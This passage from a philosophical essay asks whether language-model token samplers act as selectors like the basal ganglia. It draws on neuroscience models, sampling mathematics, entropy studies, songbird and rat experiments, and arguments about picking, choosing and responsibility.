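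Mr. M's near-drowning shows why both might be necessary. He knew that he was drowning and how to save himself, so he had an excellent reason to swim. Either he had lost the desire to act on reasons, or he still had it and it no longer led to action. In the squeezing experiment, patients still responded emotionally to money that did not affect their effort, which favours the second explanation for a simpler motive. The experiment did not test whether the desire to act on reasons can also survive without leading to action.

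### A little person in the head

Explaining a person's decisions by an agent inside the person invites an old objection. If the inner agent weighs reasons and makes up its mind as a person does, it is a little person, or homunculus, and its decisions need the same explanation as the person's. Adding a second agent inside the first would only repeat the problem.

One answer, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized, is that an explanation can appeal to inner parts if they are simpler than the whole they help to explain. The whole task can be divided into smaller and smaller ones until none of them needs intelligence. In the 2001 model of the basal ganglia, for example, each unit adds and subtracts its inputs and compares the result with a threshold. No unit understands what feeding or escape is, yet together they let an animal run when escape has the most support.

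Velleman's proposal similarly avoids the little person, because it gives the agent's role to a desire. A desire can make a person reflect and can strengthen another motive without itself reflecting. The proposal still relies on the person's ability to judge which reason is better, and this ability also needs an explanation in terms of simpler parts.

The answer makes it hard to treat the selector as the agent itself. A selector that weighed reasons might deserve to be called an agent, but it would leave deciding unexplained. One that only compares the strength of signals can help explain deciding because it doesn't itself decide. In the selection theory, the basal ganglia are of this simpler kind, which makes them a plausible part of an agent but a poor candidate for the whole.

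*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for what Velleman calls "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", and argues that we should instead recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. On this view, the standard account of action goes wrong from the start because it describes only events and their causes, and adding another motive cannot fix it. The woman who turned down the job made the decision herself, and no desire or nucleus made it for her. She needed a working brain to do so, and the basal ganglia can be part of that brain's machinery for action without being the agent in her place.

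## Token samplers compared with the basal ganglia

A token sampler, like the basal ganglia in the selection theory, works only with the strength of competing signals. Premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that the two do the same job. For samplers, this premise can be tested unusually precisely, because one model of the basal ganglia uses nearly the same equation they do.

### Ways to pick a token

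The customer-support agent's network scored four possible moves, and the softmax function turned the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal define the common methods of choosing a single token from such a list.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, uses no random numbers. If two tokens tie, the code typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary. The same prompt gives the same output under fixed conditions, but the text can become repetitive.

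Temperature sampling draws a token at random from the softmax probabilities, which depend on the temperature T. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. The formula divides by T, so T cannot be zero, and software that accepts a setting of zero usually switches to greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, then divides each of their probabilities by the sum of those probabilities so that they add up to 1. With k = 2, the agent can only look up the order, with a probability of 0.637/0.839 = 0.759, or escalate the case, with a probability of 0.241.

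Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens add up to only 0.839, so the sampler also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.981. The number of tokens kept depends on the network's scores, so if the top token had a probability of 0.95, the sampler would keep only that one.

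The last column below shows the move that results from a random draw of 0.70.

| Method | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Look up |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | Escalate |
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | Look up |
| T = 1, k = 2 | 0.759 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 | Look up |
| T = 1, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 | Escalate |

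Here the sampling method alone determines whether a human gets involved.

### The same equation in a model of the brain

Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, asked when a brain should stop gathering evidence and act. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, the neurons that respond to motion are noisy, so the most active ones at any moment may favour the wrong direction. Neurons elsewhere in the cortex seem to add up this evidence over time.

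The simplest stopping rule is to act when the total for any option reaches a fixed level. It is faster, for the same accuracy, to take account of how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Bogacz and Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia carry out a statistical test that does this, the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test. The test estimates the probability that each action is the one with the strongest evidence. The logarithm of this probability is

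Lᵢ = yᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(yₖ).

Here yᵢ is the salience of action i, which is the evidence gathered for it so far multiplied by a constant called the gain. In the 2001 model, yᵢ stood for the output instead. Σₖ sums over all the competing actions, including i, exp is the exponential function, and ln is the natural logarithm. The animal acts once some Lᵢ passes a threshold.

Lᵢ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, but neurons cannot fire at negative rates. Bogacz and Gurney therefore proposed that the output nuclei carry −Lᵢ. As the evidence for an action grows relative to its rivals, the output for it falls, and the action is selected by disinhibition when that output drops below a threshold.

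In their model, the cortex supplies the saliences, and the direct pathway subtracts yᵢ from the output. The subthalamic nucleus and the GPe supply the other term. Let S be the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus and G the activity of the GPe. Suppose that the subthalamic neurons for action i fire at a rate of exp(yᵢ − G), and that G = S − ln S. Adding up the subthalamic neurons gives

S = exp(−G) Σₖ exp(yₖ) = S exp(−S) Σₖ exp(yₖ).

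Dividing both sides by S and rearranging gives S = ln Σₖ exp(yₖ), which is exactly the term the test needs.

This derivation requires the firing rate of subthalamic neurons to grow exponentially with their input, which is very unusual. Bogacz and Gurney found that exponential curves fitted published recordings well. They also simulated choices between ten options with an error rate of 1 per cent. Even a version with a simplified GPe took 607 milliseconds on average, compared with 628 for a model based on mutual inhibition and 676 for the fixed-level rule.

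So a circuit like the basal ganglia could run this test, but it is less clear that the basal ganglia do. If the output nuclei carry −Lᵢ, their activity should follow the evidence while an animal deliberates. In Thura and Cisek's monkeys, GPi activity barely reflected the evidence until the animals committed to a choice. This counts against the model, at least for choices between two reaches.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax function gives the matching equation for a language model:

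ln pᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, zᵢ is its logit, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The two equations have the same form, with zᵢ/T in place of yᵢ. The gain in the brain model corresponds to 1/T.

The match is exact, but it is weaker evidence of a shared function than it seems, because the same formula is used in many other settings. Bogacz and Gurney derived it from Bayes' theorem by assuming that all the options were equally likely initially. Hydari and Iqbal note that it also appears in multinomial logit models of how people choose between alternatives. Language models also use the softmax function inside the network, to set how much weight each earlier token receives. Whether a sampler does the same job as the basal ganglia therefore depends on what happens to the probabilities next.

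### Drawing at once or waiting for evidence

Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampler with T = 1 immediately picks one option according to these probabilities.

Now suppose the scores are saliences in the brain model and the threshold is a probability of 0.9, so Lᵢ must exceed ln 0.9, or about −0.105. The leading action is at −0.41, so the animal waits. If the evidence keeps growing in the same proportions, the leading action's probability rises to 0.87 and then 0.95, and the first action is selected.

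| Saliences | Probabilities | L for the leader | Brain model | Temperature with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.41 | Waits | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | −0.14 | Waits | 1/2 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | −0.05 | Selects the leader | 1/3 |

Doubling the evidence changes the probabilities in the same way as halving the temperature, because both turn 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0. But a lower temperature adds no information. It only makes the sampler choose the highest-scoring token more often, whether or not that token is the right choice. Further evidence can also change which action leads. If the saliences went from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 6 and 0, the second action would take the lead with a probability of 0.95, whereas no temperature makes the second token more likely than the first.

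The term ln Σₖ exp(yₖ) also serves different purposes in the two cases. It is the same for every option, so it never affects which one is ahead. In the brain model, it affects when the leading option is far enough ahead to act on. In a random sampler, it makes the probabilities add up to 1 so that the code can draw from them. A greedy sampler doesn't need it, because the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

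### Whether the softmax belongs to the network or the sampler

Bogacz and Gurney assign the calculation of this shared term to the basal ganglia, with the cortex supplying only the saliences. The split is less clear in a language model. Hydari and Iqbal treat the softmax as part of the model's computation and the choice of a token from the probabilities as a separate stage. But temperature is a sampling setting, and the logits are divided by it before the softmax, so sampling code usually has to compute the softmax itself.

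If the softmax counts as part of the sampler, the sampler reproduces most of Bogacz and Gurney's circuit, but not the threshold. If the softmax counts as part of the network, the sampler only discards unlikely tokens and draws a random number, and neither step appears in their model.

However, their own mathematics suggests that premise 4 should not depend on this. They considered a cortex in which the options already inhibit one another, so that every salience falls by the same amount, c. The output of the basal ganglia doesn't change, because

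−(yᵢ − c) + ln Σₖ exp(yₖ − c) = −yᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(yₖ).

A language model could similarly subtract the shared term from its own logits before passing them to the sampler, without changing the probabilities the sampler produces. The step that selects one of several options is therefore a better test of premise 4. In ordinary software, the sampler performs that step.

### What an ordinary sampler cannot do

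A sampler must produce a token every time it runs, even if the network gives 100,000 tokens exactly the same score. One token in the vocabulary ends the output, but the sampler chooses it as it would any other token, based on the network's score. The basal ganglia model can leave every action inhibited when no option has enough support, in which case a rat might sit still.

Samplers also keep almost no record of earlier steps. Usually only the state of the random number generator carries over, although some samplers track which tokens have appeared to penalise repetition. This differs less from the basal ganglia than it seems, because in Bogacz and Gurney's model the cortex stores the accumulated evidence, much as a language model's context is stored outside the sampler.

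The lack of a threshold matters more, particularly if the basal ganglia adjust the threshold to suit the situation. *Decision threshold learning in the Basal Ganglia for multiple alternatives* (Griffith, Baker and Lepora, 2025) extends the model so that it learns how long to take before choosing. The extended model searches for the threshold that minimizes the expected combined penalty for time and mistakes.

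The worked example shows why the best threshold varies with the penalty for a mistake. The chance that the leading option is wrong is about 0.33 after one observation, 0.13 after two and 0.05 after three. If the penalty is 1 for each observation and 10 for a mistake, the expected total penalties are 4.3, 3.3 and 3.5, so it is best to act after two observations. If the penalty for a mistake is 20, the totals are 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0, so a third observation is worthwhile.

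In Griffith and colleagues' model, a cue from the surroundings indicates how much an animal loses by waiting, and the direct and indirect pathways adjust how much evidence it needs before acting. Activity in the direct pathway reduces that amount, and activity in the indirect pathway increases it. Suppose the direct pathway lowers the output for the leading action by 0.05. After two observations, the output is 0.09 instead of 0.14. This is below the threshold of 0.105, so the animal acts one observation sooner.

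The nearest equivalents in a sampler are the temperature, k and p. Most samplers keep these settings fixed throughout an output and do not adjust them according to how well earlier choices turned out. An ordinary sampler also has no access to the conversation, so it treats the same scores in the same way whether the next token belongs to a joke or to an irreversible bank transfer, although the network's scores may reflect the difference.

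Some less common samplers come closer to waiting. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes one that revises blocks of text through repeated rounds of sampling. It skips blocks where the model is confident and uses the extra rounds on blocks where the model is uncertain.

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) analyses a common method that fills in the most confident predictions first. Under the paper's assumptions, this method always waits to fill a position that has several plausible continuations until the more certain tokens around it are in place, at any token temperature. This delay resembles an animal gathering evidence before acting. The paper treats it as a drawback because it reduces the variety of the output.

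These exceptions show that token samplers can take uncertainty into account, but they do not make the standard sampler in most language agents any more like the brain model.

### Postponing an answer by writing

A defender of premise 4 could reply that language models do wait. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token changes the context the network uses to score the next one. The answer would then correspond to the animal's action, and the reasoning would correspond to the time the animal spends gathering evidence.

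In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, or branching factor, and found that it often falls as a model writes. Long reasoning puts the answer later in the text, where fewer continuations are plausible, so the answer varies less between runs.

In a controlled test, however, Yang and colleagues found that most of the increase in predictability did not depend on the task. A model tends to narrow its options simply by continuing from its own earlier text, which can make an answer more stable without making it more likely to be right.

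Even when the reasoning improves the answer, the delay comes from the whole loop of network, sampler and context, not from the sampler alone. The sampler draws each reasoning token as promptly as it would draw the answer. The network produces the scores, and the context stores the progress so far. The reasoning ends when a token that closes it gets a high enough score and the sampler picks it. A chance draw can therefore prolong the reasoning or end it early, but nothing in the sampler checks whether the model has reasoned for long enough.

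Some programs outside the sampler do check this. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) proposes ending a chain of reasoning once further steps stop changing the distribution of answers. Other programs generate many complete answers and use the sequential probability ratio test, which is the two-option case of Bogacz and Gurney's test. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies it to the leading answer, testing whether the model gives that answer at a low rate p₀ or a high rate p₁.

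Suppose p₀ is 0.3 and p₁ is 0.7. Each answer that agrees with the leading answer multiplies the evidence for the higher rate by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each answer that disagrees divides it by the same amount. *ConSol* (2025), which uses the test to stop sampling lines of reasoning, explains how to set the limits. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of one kind of error and a 10 per cent chance of the other gives an upper limit of 0.9/0.05 = 18 and a lower limit of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Three agreeing answers bring the evidence to 12.7, so the program generates another. A fourth brings it to 29.6, and the program returns the leading answer.

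A program that repeatedly runs a language model and compares the results is much closer to the basal ganglia model than a token sampler is, because it collects noisy evidence, applies a threshold and can delay its choice. But such a program is an orchestration controller rather than a token sampler.

### How often the sampler has a real choice

A sampler can only settle a competition if more than one token has a realistic chance. Researchers measure this with entropy,

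H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.83. Yang and colleagues' branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy, so two equally likely tokens at every step give a branching factor of 2.

At most steps, a token sampler has almost nothing to choose between. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answer problems from a mathematics competition at T = 1 and collected more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64 per cent of the tokens, so the top token had a probability of more than 99.8 per cent in those cases. Only 20 per cent of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672.

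Wang and colleagues call the tokens in this top fifth "forking tokens" because they often mark points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Typical examples are "wait", "however" and "suppose". Tokens with very low entropy tend to complete a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

To test whether the forks matter, the researchers changed the temperature separately at forks and at other tokens. Lowering it only at forks hurt the model's performance much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the output nonsensical. Changing the temperature therefore has different effects at different tokens, so using one temperature for the whole output is a compromise.

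High entropy does not always indicate an important choice. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability was split between "company" and "company's". It recommends testing whether a choice matters by trying each token and comparing how the text continues. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classed the top 30 per cent of tokens as high-entropy and found that fewer than 10 per cent of those, or less than 3 per cent of all tokens, helped to plan the solution. Most of the other high-entropy tokens varied the wording or the details of a calculation.

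Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured which tokens the sampler picks. They had seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each generate one answer to each of 230 mathematics problems, using the sampling settings that the models' makers recommend. Depending on the model, 95.2 to 97.5 per cent of the tokens were the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would have picked. Between 64 and 78 per cent of all tokens were both the top choice and nearly certain. With Qwen3-8B, the sampler picked a different token from the top choice about 31 times in every 1,000.

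A few of these departures made a wrong answer much more likely. Ko and colleagues looked for cliff tokens, after which the chance of reaching the right answer drops sharply. At every position, they had the model finish the solution 64 times and counted how often it succeeded. In one solution, the model needed the prime factors of 1,092 and wrote a second 7 instead of a 3. Most continuations from there led to a wrong answer.

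Cliff tokens seem to trigger failures. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to school-level problems and let the model continue from just before the first cliff token. It reached the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when it continued from just after the token.

Lower-ranked tokens made up only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of all tokens, but those drawn at high entropy accounted for 18 to 62 per cent of the cliff tokens. When the researchers replaced 17 such tokens in Qwen3-8B with the network's top-ranked token, the chance of success rose in 15 cases. In those cases, the sampler had selected a worse token than the one the network ranked highest.

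The network was responsible for many of the other failures. It ranked between 38 and 82 per cent of cliff tokens first, so greedy decoding would have picked them too. In both model families that Ko and colleagues compared, lower-ranked draws accounted for a smaller share of failures in the largest model than in the smallest. The models were all small and the problems all mathematical, so the figures may be quite different for the much larger models that run current agents.

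Training can also leave the sampler with fewer options. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after alignment, further training to make a model follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Alignment divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and could reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. This helps explain why changing the sampling method often has little effect on aligned models.

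Together, the measurements suggest that the network usually settles the competition between candidate tokens before the sampler runs. The sampler can still count as a selector, because a switch can matter even if it rarely changes the outcome. But only a small share of the sampler's draws have much effect on an agent's behaviour, and many of those affect only the phrasing.

### The sampler as a selector

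Redgrave and colleagues' requirements for a good selector make it possible to compare the two mechanisms without relying on the shared equation.

| Requirement | Greedy sampler | Random sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale for all competitors | Met, using the network's logits | Met, using the network's logits |
| Decisive win for a slight lead | Met | Not met |
| No interference from losers | Met | Met |
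| Persistence of the winner | Left to the network | Left to the network |
| Priorities that change with experience | Left to the network's training | Left to the network's training |

Samplers do best at preventing interference. Only one token enters the context, so losing tokens cannot be partly expressed in the output the way losing actions were in the robot with high simulated dopamine.

Random samplers do worst at turning a slight lead into a clear win. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, a greedy sampler always takes the first, but a random sampler with T = 1 takes it just 52 per cent of the time. This is a failure only if the selector is supposed to favour the best-supported option. Engineers often want this behaviour because variety can be useful.

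Neither kind of sampler makes the winner persist. If an agent has begun to look up an order, it usually continues because the earlier tokens raise the network's scores for the rest of the request. In the brain, persistence depends partly on a loop through the cortex, so the basal ganglia do not meet this requirement alone either. Samplers and the basal ganglia differ more clearly on the requirement about experience. Reward changes connections onto striatal neurons, which are inside the brain's selector, while a standard sampler has no part that learns.

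Premise 4 is therefore true of samplers only if the job is to reduce several scored proposals to one that takes effect. A greedy sampler does this roughly as the selection theory describes, and a random one follows the theory less closely. If the job also includes holding back every proposal until one has enough support, or learning how much support is enough, an ordinary sampler does not do it. This difference probably doesn't undermine the weak use of the precedent, which needs only an example of a separate selector inside an agent. The strong use fails for samplers unless its defenders can explain why reducing many options to one is what makes a selector part of an agent.

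## Random variation inside brains and language models

A random sampler often picks a token that the network ranked second or third. A pseudo-random number has nothing to do with what an agent is trying to achieve, so one could object that a device acting on such numbers interferes with the agent and cannot be part of it. This objection assumes that randomness in an agent's behaviour is always interference.

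Someone learning to throw darts has a slight tremor in her hand, which is noise and only makes her miss. She also varies her grip to find out whether another throw works better, and this is variation with a purpose. When she aims at the triple twenty because it scores the most, she is making a choice for a reason. A sampler doesn't have reasons, but it might still supply variation with a purpose, as one part of a songbird's brain seems to do.

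### How young finches vary their songs

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by trial and error. He produces a highly variable song, compares it with his memory of an adult tutor's, and gradually settles on a stable copy. In the brain pathway that produces the song, an area called HVC drives another called RA, which controls the singing muscles through the brainstem. A second circuit runs from Area X, which is in the basal ganglia, through the thalamus to an area called LMAN, which also connects to RA. LMAN is this circuit's output, although it resembles cortex and lies outside the basal ganglia.

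In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) silenced LMAN on both sides of the brain with a drug that stops neurons from firing. The birds typically resumed singing 30 to 90 minutes later, and their songs were much more regular.

The researchers measured the change by comparing ten renditions of each syllable before the injection with ten after it, in six birds aged 59 to 72 days. On their scale, 0 means the renditions are identical and 1 means they differ as much as syllables from unrelated birds. The average for 25 syllables fell from 0.46 to 0.26, and every syllable became less variable. This removed three-quarters of the difference in variability between the young birds' songs and the regular song that adult males sing to females. The order of the syllables also became about as regular as an adult's. The variability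 had returned by the next day.

A shorter-acting drug had a similar effect that wore off sooner, as expected. Injecting the original drug about 1.25 millimetres away made no significant difference. So silencing LMAN very probably caused the loss of variability, rather than the injection itself or the drug spreading.

Recordings from young birds suggest that LMAN supplies the variation. The 17 neurons that the researchers identified as connecting LMAN to RA fired about 12 times a second when the bird was quiet and 39 times a second when it sang. Their firing pattern changed each time the bird repeated its song. The average correlation between renditions was 0.054, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the song-producing pathway of adult birds. Using a drug to block the type of receptor through which LMAN excites RA also made the song more regular, without noticeably changing the average sound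 of the syllables. But the drug affects other connections too, so LMAN might instead regulate randomness that arises within RA.

In 13 of the 17 neurons, the firing was related to the song slightly more than chance would predict, so it was not completely random. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may push the variation towards the song the bird is trying to learn, which would make its search more efficient.

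### Turning the variation up and down

In *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018) gave neurons in adult finches artificial receptors, so that a drug could excite or inhibit those neurons. Exciting LMAN made repetitions of a syllable vary more, and inhibiting it made them vary less. Neither changed the syllable's average features.

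Area X had a weaker, opposite effect. Exciting it made syllables more regular and inhibiting it made them more variable. Heston and colleagues could not tell how the drug affected each of the dozen or more cell types in Area X, so it is unclear how the basal ganglia restrain the variation.

The changes were about as large as natural ones. A male's song varies less when he sings to a female than when he sings alone, and this shift requires dopamine receptors in Area X. Females that heard recordings called more after songs from males whose LMAN had been excited, so they could detect at least some of the artificial changes.

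### Why LMAN resembles a sampler

In the selection theory, the basal ganglia select the best-supported action. LMAN instead adds variation to a song that another pathway can produce by itself. A language model's network can likewise produce fluent text with a greedy sampler, and a random sampler adds variety. Silencing LMAN is therefore roughly like switching to greedy decoding, and exciting it is like raising the temperature.

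The comparison is inexact in three ways. A sampler picks one token from a list of candidates that the network has already scored, so it rarely picks unlikely ones, whereas LMAN shifts continuous features of a sound, such as its pitch. The sampler's random numbers are unrelated to the text, but LMAN's activity may be biased towards a better song. A finch also adjusts his own variability to his audience, while a developer or user usually fixes the temperature in advance.

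The biggest difference is that the finch learns from the variation in his song. He hears the result and improves. Young birds with permanent damage to LMAN end up with an impoverished song that becomes fixed too early. A language model answering a customer's question usually learns nothing from whether a surprising token led to a good answer.

LMAN is still a counterexample to the claim that a source of randomness cannot be part of an agent. It is living tissue of the finch, and it passes the two-way test for being part of the mechanism behind his singing, because changing LMAN changes the song and singing changes LMAN's activity. This gives samplers a second precedent for the weak use, but neither LMAN nor the basal ganglia shows that samplers are part of an agent.

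### Random choices in rats

Dopamine seems to affect how randomly animals choose between actions. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) let rats press one of three levers. In the easier version of the task, the best lever gave food 87.5 per cent of the time and the other two 6.25 per cent. In the harder version, the figures were 62.5 and 18.75 per cent. The best lever changed every 24 trials without any signal, so the rats had to keep finding it again.

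Before some sessions, the rats received one of three doses of flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. They still learned which lever was best. But at higher doses, they more often switched away from that lever immediately after it had produced a reward, even late in a block of trials, when they'd had plenty of time to identify it.

The researchers fitted a model in which a rat keeps an estimate Q of each lever's value. After pressing a lever, it updates the estimate by

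Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is 1 if the lever paid out and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. The estimates for the other levers fade towards zero. The sampler's softmax function then turns the estimates into a probability of pressing each lever, with Q in place of the logit and a number β in place of 1/T. The drug had no detectable effect on α, but the two higher doses clearly lowered β, which is equivalent to raising the temperature.

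Suppose a rat's estimates for three levers are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 5, it presses the lever it rates highest 94 per cent of the time. With β = 2.5, this falls to 74 per cent, although the rat's estimates are the same.

Cinotti and colleagues also proved that the fall in β has another possible explanation. If the drug halves the effect of each reward, every estimate is half as large. The rat in the example then has estimates of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and with β still at 5, it again presses the best lever 74 per cent of the time. The rats' choices therefore don't show whether the drug acts on the step that turns values into choices, as a sampler's temperature does, or on the values themselves, which would be more like shrinking the network's logits.

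A good fit to the softmax function does not show that the rat's brain draws random numbers. A distracted or less motivated rat might also look more random, although Cinotti and colleagues think the unchanged learning rate counts against this explanation. Researchers can read the random draw in a sampler's code, but what they call randomness in a rat is partly whatever the fitted model fails to predict.

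### Disagreement about the direction of dopamine's effect

Other evidence links low dopamine to more random choices. Cinotti and colleagues cite an experiment on two macaques in which injecting a dopamine blocker into the striatum made decisions noisier. They also cite simulations by Humphries and others that predict such an effect. *Activation, but not inhibition, of the indirect pathway disrupts choice rejection* reports that mice chose more randomly when the indirect pathway was excited or the direct one was inhibited. Low dopamine should also shift the balance toward the indirect pathway.

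But Cinotti and colleagues also discuss a study in which researchers interpreted the behaviour of mice with unusually high dopamine as more random. And *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* describes a model in which a large enough dopamine signal briefly raises the temperature.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of exploration. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, distinguish random exploration from directed exploration, in which an animal favours options it knows little about. Suppose a rat estimates one lever's value at 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another's at 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If it adds the uncertainty to the value, the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so it tries the less familiar lever. In their model, dopamine signals novelty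 and encourages directed exploration. More dopamine could then make an animal more curious about unfamiliar options and its choices less random.

An ordinary sampler cannot explore in a directed way, because it receives one score for each token and no measure of how reliable that score is. If the basal ganglia use uncertainty as Wang, Lak and colleagues propose, they have another function that a sampler lacks.

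### Picking a can of soup

People also have to act when they have no reason to prefer one option. A shopper who wants one of several identical cans of soup takes one. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued in 1977 that she picks a can rather than chooses it. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that we choose when our preferences determine what we take, and pick when we are indifferent between the options.

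Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, connects the soup cans with Buridan's ass, an old philosophical puzzle about a hungry animal standing between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the animal could act only on a preference, it would starve. Champagne argues that rational agents must have some power to pick, and objects to attempts to explain this power away, for example by suggesting that the light makes one can more noticeable. In Champagne's view, adding such a hidden influence turns picking into choosing.

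This objection seems mistaken, because something can influence the shopper without being one of her reasons. The light, or a random fluctuation in her brain, might cause her to reach for the left-hand can without giving her a reason to choose it. A shopper who could not break ties would be worse at acting, so it would be strange to exclude a tie-breaking mechanism from the agent just because it does not respond to reasons.

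However, the shopper could also toss a coin. The coin is not part of her, because she has to see how it lands and then act on the result, much as Mr. M had to hear his wife's prompts. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) treats randomizing as a separate way of deciding when reasons run out, alongside picking, deferring and judging.

A sampled token is harder to classify. The network processes it at the next step, which looks a little like the shopper reading the coin. But this similarity puts the sampler outside the agent only if the network alone is the agent, which is the point in dispute. And if the token completes a command, the controller can run that command before the network processes anything else.

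### Ties between tokens

Many of a sampler's draws are like picking one of several identical cans. If a model gives "big" and "large" equal probability, and the rest of the answer will be the same either way, it doesn't matter which word the sampler draws. A greedy sampler that breaks ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary picks just as well, so picking doesn't require randomness.

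However, two options can have equal probabilities even when there is reason to prefer one, because a token's probability is an estimate of how likely it is to come next, not of how good its consequences would be. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and an agent gives "approve" and "refuse" a probability of 0.5 each. If the company's rules and records support both answers equally, the sampler picks between them, even though the result matters a great deal to the customer. Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that people can also pick when much is at stake, because picking depends on whether the reasons are balanced.

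If the rules clearly require approval and the network has not taken them into account, there was a reason to choose one option, and a random draw is a poor substitute for finding that reason. Sometimes the sampler draws a bad token even though the network strongly favoured a good one, as happened at some of Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens. Like the tremor in the dart player's hand, such a draw overrides a preference that had already formed, so it is neither picking nor choosing.

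Occasionally choosing a less-favoured option can be a good policy, even when there is no reason for any single choice. A young finch must sing some wrong notes to improve, though he has no reason to sing any particular one.

### Keshet's argument about authorship

Keshet gives the most direct argument that randomness contributes nothing to agency. It has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
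2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the abilities in premise 2.

Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for their outputs.

A thermometer that reads 22°C illustrates premise 2. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because the thought means something to them. Keshet holds that a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading.

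Keshet argues that sampling does not help show that a language model acts freely, even though it allows the same prompt to produce different answers, as if the model could have done otherwise. Randomness makes an output less predictable without making anyone its author. On this view, an action is free because the agent can own it and answer for it, and a random draw does not help the agent do either. This seems right, because a person's arm movement would not be any more their own if the roll of a die determined it.

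Premise 4 is more controversial. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by what they do, could say that a model has meaningful states if its internal processes play the right roles. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that the states mean anything to the system. But functionalists usually also care about the processes in between, so this answer does not settle the dispute.

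Even if all of Keshet's premises are true, they are about responsibility, not about what counts as part of an agent. Keshet contrasts deliberate deception with harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure. The person is usually not to blame for that harm, but the neurons behind the seizure are still part of the person. LMAN is also part of the finch, even though it is not committed to any note. A mechanism such as the basal ganglia can therefore be part of an agent without being the one that decides or is responsible.

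### Sampling during training

Keshet also writes that sampling plays no role in training and begins only when people use the model. This is true of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. At each step, the network receives the real preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have produced.

It is not true of reinforcement learning on sampled outputs, which developers now commonly use after pretraining. The model generates answers with a random sampler, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. In a simple version of the method, the logit zⱼ of each token j changes by

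Δzⱼ = ηA(cⱼ − pⱼ),

where η is the step size, A is how much better the answer scored than expected, pⱼ is the token's probability, and cⱼ is 1 for the token that the sampler drew and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the customer-support agent draws "escalate", which has a probability of 0.202, and the result is better than expected. With η = 1 and A = 1, which make the step far larger than is realistic, the logit for escalating rises by 0.798 and the other logits fall.

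| | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Change in logit | −0.637 | +0.798 | −0.142 | −0.019 |
| Probability after | 0.363 | 0.483 | 0.133 | 0.020 |

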